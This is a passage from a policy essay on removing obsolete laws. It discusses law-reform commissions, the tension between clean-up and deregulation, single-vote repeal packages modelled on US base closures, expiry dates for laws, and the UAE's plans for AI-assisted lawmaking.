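Other commissions have had no money. New York's has gone without state funding since 2016, and some members still work as volunteers. Northern Ireland's has not operated since 2015, although it still exists in law and got a new chair in 2021. Ho and colleagues report that only about half of the American state commissions are allowed to recommend removing a law.

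Finished recommendations also wait for years. In 2006 a national body that drafts model laws for the states recommended one on preventing child abduction, and Washington State's legislature first considered it in 2023. When accepted proposals don't become law, the Law Commission in London blames a lack of parliamentary time or a change in ministers' priorities. Its repeal bills usually need little debate, so a lack of time for them mostly reflects priorities. John Saunders, who used to run the commission's repeal work, called Parliament "brilliant at making the laws" but less good at removing them, according to the Heritage Foundation.

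A few more lawyers would have helped California, and a budget would help New York. More lawyers or money would do little for the British bill, which needs a government willing to schedule time for it in Parliament.

### Clean-up and deregulation

People who distrust clean-ups often suspect that the real aim is to weaken rules that businesses dislike. They have some reason to, because whoever draws up the list of obsolete rules decides what "obsolete" means, even though the word sounds factual, and few people will read hundreds of pages to check.

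Argentina's government sent its "leaf-litter" bill to Congress in October 2024 to strike about 70 laws it considered obsolete, superfluous or unconstitutional. One, from 1990, ordered a permanent census of infrastructure that nobody ever carried out. The government also wanted to repeal a 2011 law that declared the public research and production of medicines to be in the national interest. It called that law a mere declaration, but supporters of public drug production could reasonably reply that a declaration helps them argue for funding.

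The bill lapsed without a vote, and the government reintroduced it in March 2026. The lower house passed a shorter version in May. The items it dropped included two repeals that would have taken benefits away from legislators. The Senate had not voted on the bill by the end of July.

Ho and colleagues answer that clean-up and deregulation have different aims. They argue that removing provisions that no longer work makes government more effective, which people who favour regulation should also want. An inspector who spends a week on a useless report has a week less for inspections. They also point out that administrations of both parties have tried to clear out old rules.

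Supporters of deregulation can argue that reviewers should also ask whether each rule is still a good idea. A rule can work exactly as intended and still impose burdens that far outweigh its benefits, and a review that ignores such rules may leave the largest burdens in place. Someone has to read the whole code for a clean-up anyway, so it seems wasteful not to evaluate the rules at the same time.

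Sometimes the two aims coincide. In 2011 the US Environmental Protection Agency planned to drop a requirement for petrol pumps to capture fumes, because newer cars captured the fumes themselves. The agency expected the change to save $87 million a year. The proposal drew only 30 comments, which suggests that people accept deregulation fairly calmly when a rule really is redundant.

A bill can meet opposition when its sponsors present it as technical but it also changes policy. In 1981 the opposition came from conservatives. The Heritage Foundation's *The Criminal Code Reform Act of 1981 (S.1630)* warned that the latest criminal code bill, at 425 pages, went "far beyond" a recodification. The bill's sponsors ranged from Strom Thurmond on the right to Edward Kennedy on the left, but that did not reassure the critics. In the follow-up, *The Criminal Code Reform Act of 1981 (S.1630) Part II*,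 Calio (1982) noted that hardly anyone disputed the need for reform. The dispute was over what else was in the bill. San Francisco's supervisors had a similar argument in 2026 over a clean-up ordinance that also made audits of surveillance technology less frequent.

A reader who finds one hidden policy change has good reason to doubt the other 400 pages, and most legislators don't have time to check them. For this reason, James Sensenbrenner, a Republican congressman, wanted a later criminal code bill he sponsored to be "policy neutral". He told a hearing in 2014 that the effort would otherwise "go down in flames". Congress did not pass his bill either.

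The safest approach is to use two bills, one for technical changes and one for policy changes. Drafters could ask whether repealing each provision would immediately change the rights, duties or penalties of anyone outside the government. The coin report would go in the technical bill because its repeal would not. The petrol-pump rule would go in the policy bill, with the evidence about newer cars, because repealing it changes what a petrol station must do. Argentina's medicines law would also go in the policy bill, since people disagree about whether it has any effect.

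Nobody has enforced San Francisco's bread-box rule for decades, but it also belongs in the policy bill, where the supervisors can debate it briefly.

### A commission and a single vote

Ho and colleagues propose permanent commissions, which they call Sludge Units, to maintain the law. Independent experts would review parts of the United States Code on a regular cycle and send Congress a package of repeals and corrections. Congress would have to vote on it quickly, as a whole and without amendments.

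They take the idea from the commissions that closed American military bases. Most bases bring jobs to some legislator's district, and for about ten years before 1988 Congress prevented almost all major closures. To see why a single vote helped, suppose five districts each have one outdated base. Each base is worth $4 million a year to its own district and costs every district $1 million in taxes.

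| | Districts that keep their base | Districts that lose it |
|---|---|---|
| All five bases stay open | Lose $1 million each | |
| Three districts trade votes to save theirs | Gain $1 million each | Lose $3 million each |
| All five bases close | | Break even |

All five districts do better if every base closes than if every base stays open. But if legislators can amend the list, any three of them can do better still by agreeing to save one another's bases. The other two will try to make a deal of their own, and in the end all five bases may stay open. A ban on amendments rules out these deals. It also gives legislators political cover, since they can tell voters that the commission chose the bases.

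The method worked, and all five rounds of closures from 1988 to 2005 took effect. But the rounds from 1991 onwards had another advantage, which Ho and colleagues' proposal lacks: legislators could close bases by doing nothing. Once the president had accepted the commission's list, it took effect unless Congress passed a resolution against it within 45 days.

A commission's list of old statutes probably couldn't take effect without a vote of Congress, as a base-closure list can. The executive can close a base, but repealing a statute takes another Act of Congress. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the president cancel parts of statutes after signing them, and a law that let a commission's list repeal statutes automatically would face much the same objection. Congress would have to vote for each package, and it could change its own rules to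 avoid the vote. The base-closure method might suit regulations better, because agencies can repeal those themselves.

The closures also show that trust can disappear quickly. In 1995 President Clinton accepted the list but promised to save jobs at two large depots on it, in California and Texas, by moving the work to private companies. Republicans accused him of looking after voters in two important states, and ten years passed before the next round. That round was estimated to cost $21 billion but ended up costing about $35 billion, and in the 2010s Congress repeatedly refused requests for another.

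The main objection to the proposal is that it weakens deliberation. A legislator who finds one mistake in a package of 800 repeals must either accept the mistake or reject the other 799. San Francisco's supervisors restored several reports, including one on sexual harassment, before they passed their ordinance. Ho and colleagues cite such changes as evidence that the legislative process provided a check, but their proposal would not have allowed those changes. The political cover is also a drawback, because voters can't easily hold anyone responsible for a bad repeal if every legislator blames the experts.

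Ho and colleagues reply that their commission would have a much easier job than the base-closing commission, since nobody loses when Congress repeals a report on a dead programme. That is true of the coin report, but their definition of code rot also includes rules that have piled up until nobody can follow them, such as New Jersey's 7,000 pages on unemployment insurance. A commission that rewrote those rules would be deciding who gets benefits, so legislators should be able to amend its package.

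The reply also weakens the case for banning amendments. If hardly anyone gains from an obsolete provision, there are few votes to trade, so legislators could be allowed to remove items from the package but not add any. In the imaginary state code, reviewers sent the legislature 760 obsolete provisions and, by mistake, 48 working ones. Suppose any tenth of the members can strike out an item, and they strike out 70 obsolete provisions and 30 working ones. The state still repeals 690 obsolete provisions, and mistaken repeals fall from 48 to 18. The 70 obsolete provisions that stay do little harm and can go into the next package.

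The guaranteed vote is the most useful part of the proposal. It would have dealt with the coin report years ago, and the British bill has lacked one since 2015.

### Review dates

Setting deadlines can also make legislators review old laws. The Splitting Infinity blog post *Expiring laws to stop legal rot* proposes that every law expire after 20 years unless the legislature votes to keep it. This would force interest groups to keep defending the provisions they like.

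It would also create a lot of work. Congress has been enacting more than 6,900 pages of new law every two years. Even if only half of those pages were still in use 20 years later, each Congress would have to reconsider about 3,500 old pages as well as pass its new ones. It would probably renew most of the old pages in bulk without reading them, as Idaho's legislature used to do with regulations, and anything it overlooked would lapse.

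A review date without consequences is safer, but people tend to ignore it. In 1993 President Clinton ordered agencies to reassess their existing regulations periodically, but the order had no real means of enforcement and little effect. San Francisco's supervisors have a rule that most city commissions should have an end date. In 2024 a civil grand jury, a panel of residents that investigates local government, found that about three-quarters of them had none.

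Automatic expiry makes most sense where a mistake would do little harm, and reporting duties are a good example. In 1995 Congress passed an Act that ended many recurring reports after about four years. That Act covered only reports on an existing list, so it didn't affect the coin report, which Congress created ten years later. If new reporting duties had lasted five years by default, Congress might have renewed the coin report in 2010, while the Treasury was still minting the coins for circulation. The report would then have lapsed in 2015 without anyone having to ask Congress to end it.

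Fairfax suggests preventing some of the problem by giving Congress a permanent professional staff to advise on proposed crimes. Before members voted, the staff would tell them whether existing law already covered the conduct and how the new offence would fit with the rest of the code. This would not remove any old laws, but such a staff might have kept Congress from writing so many overlapping theft statutes.

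### The United Arab Emirates

In the United Arab Emirates, the executive has much more control over lawmaking. The Cabinet prepares federal laws. The Federal National Council, a 40-member assembly with half its members appointed, can discuss bills and suggest changes but cannot block them. In April 2025, the Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to bring AI into lawmaking.

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, said the office would connect all federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet*. The system would track the effects of laws daily and regularly suggest updates. Al Khawaldeh (2025) reported in *UAE to become first country to utilise AI in writing laws* that the system would cover existing legislation as well as new bills.

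A map like this, showing each law beside the rulings that affect it, would make a compliance program much less likely to apply a provision that a court had disabled. The program could also flag local rules that a newer federal law had replaced, much as a California law made San Francisco's chapter on its redevelopment agency obsolete.

The government also expects to make laws up to 70 per cent faster, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper*. If a law takes ten months, four of them for research and drafting, AI that did all of that work instantly would save 40 per cent. To reach 70 per cent, the government would have to cut three of the remaining six months from consultation, review and approval. A country with few checks on its executive can do that more easily than the United States, but it would give people outside the government less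 time to find mistakes.

The white paper seems to recognise the danger. One of its principles puts "legislative coherence and clarity" ahead of "faster law", and another requires human oversight, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reports. Both are sensible, but the government that wrote them also decides whether it is following them. In June 2026 it announced a new federal authority for AI and data, which will report directly to the Cabinet, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). The Cabinet is therefore in charge of both the AI-assisted lawmaking and the body that oversees AI.

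There is little evidence yet of what the programme has achieved. The announcements describe an office, a design and a target, but they don't report how many laws the system has helped to repeal or correct, or how often its suggestions were wrong. The 70 per cent figure is a forecast. A burst of new legislation wouldn't prove much about the AI either, because the country could already change its laws quickly. In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, it announced changes to more than 40 laws at once.
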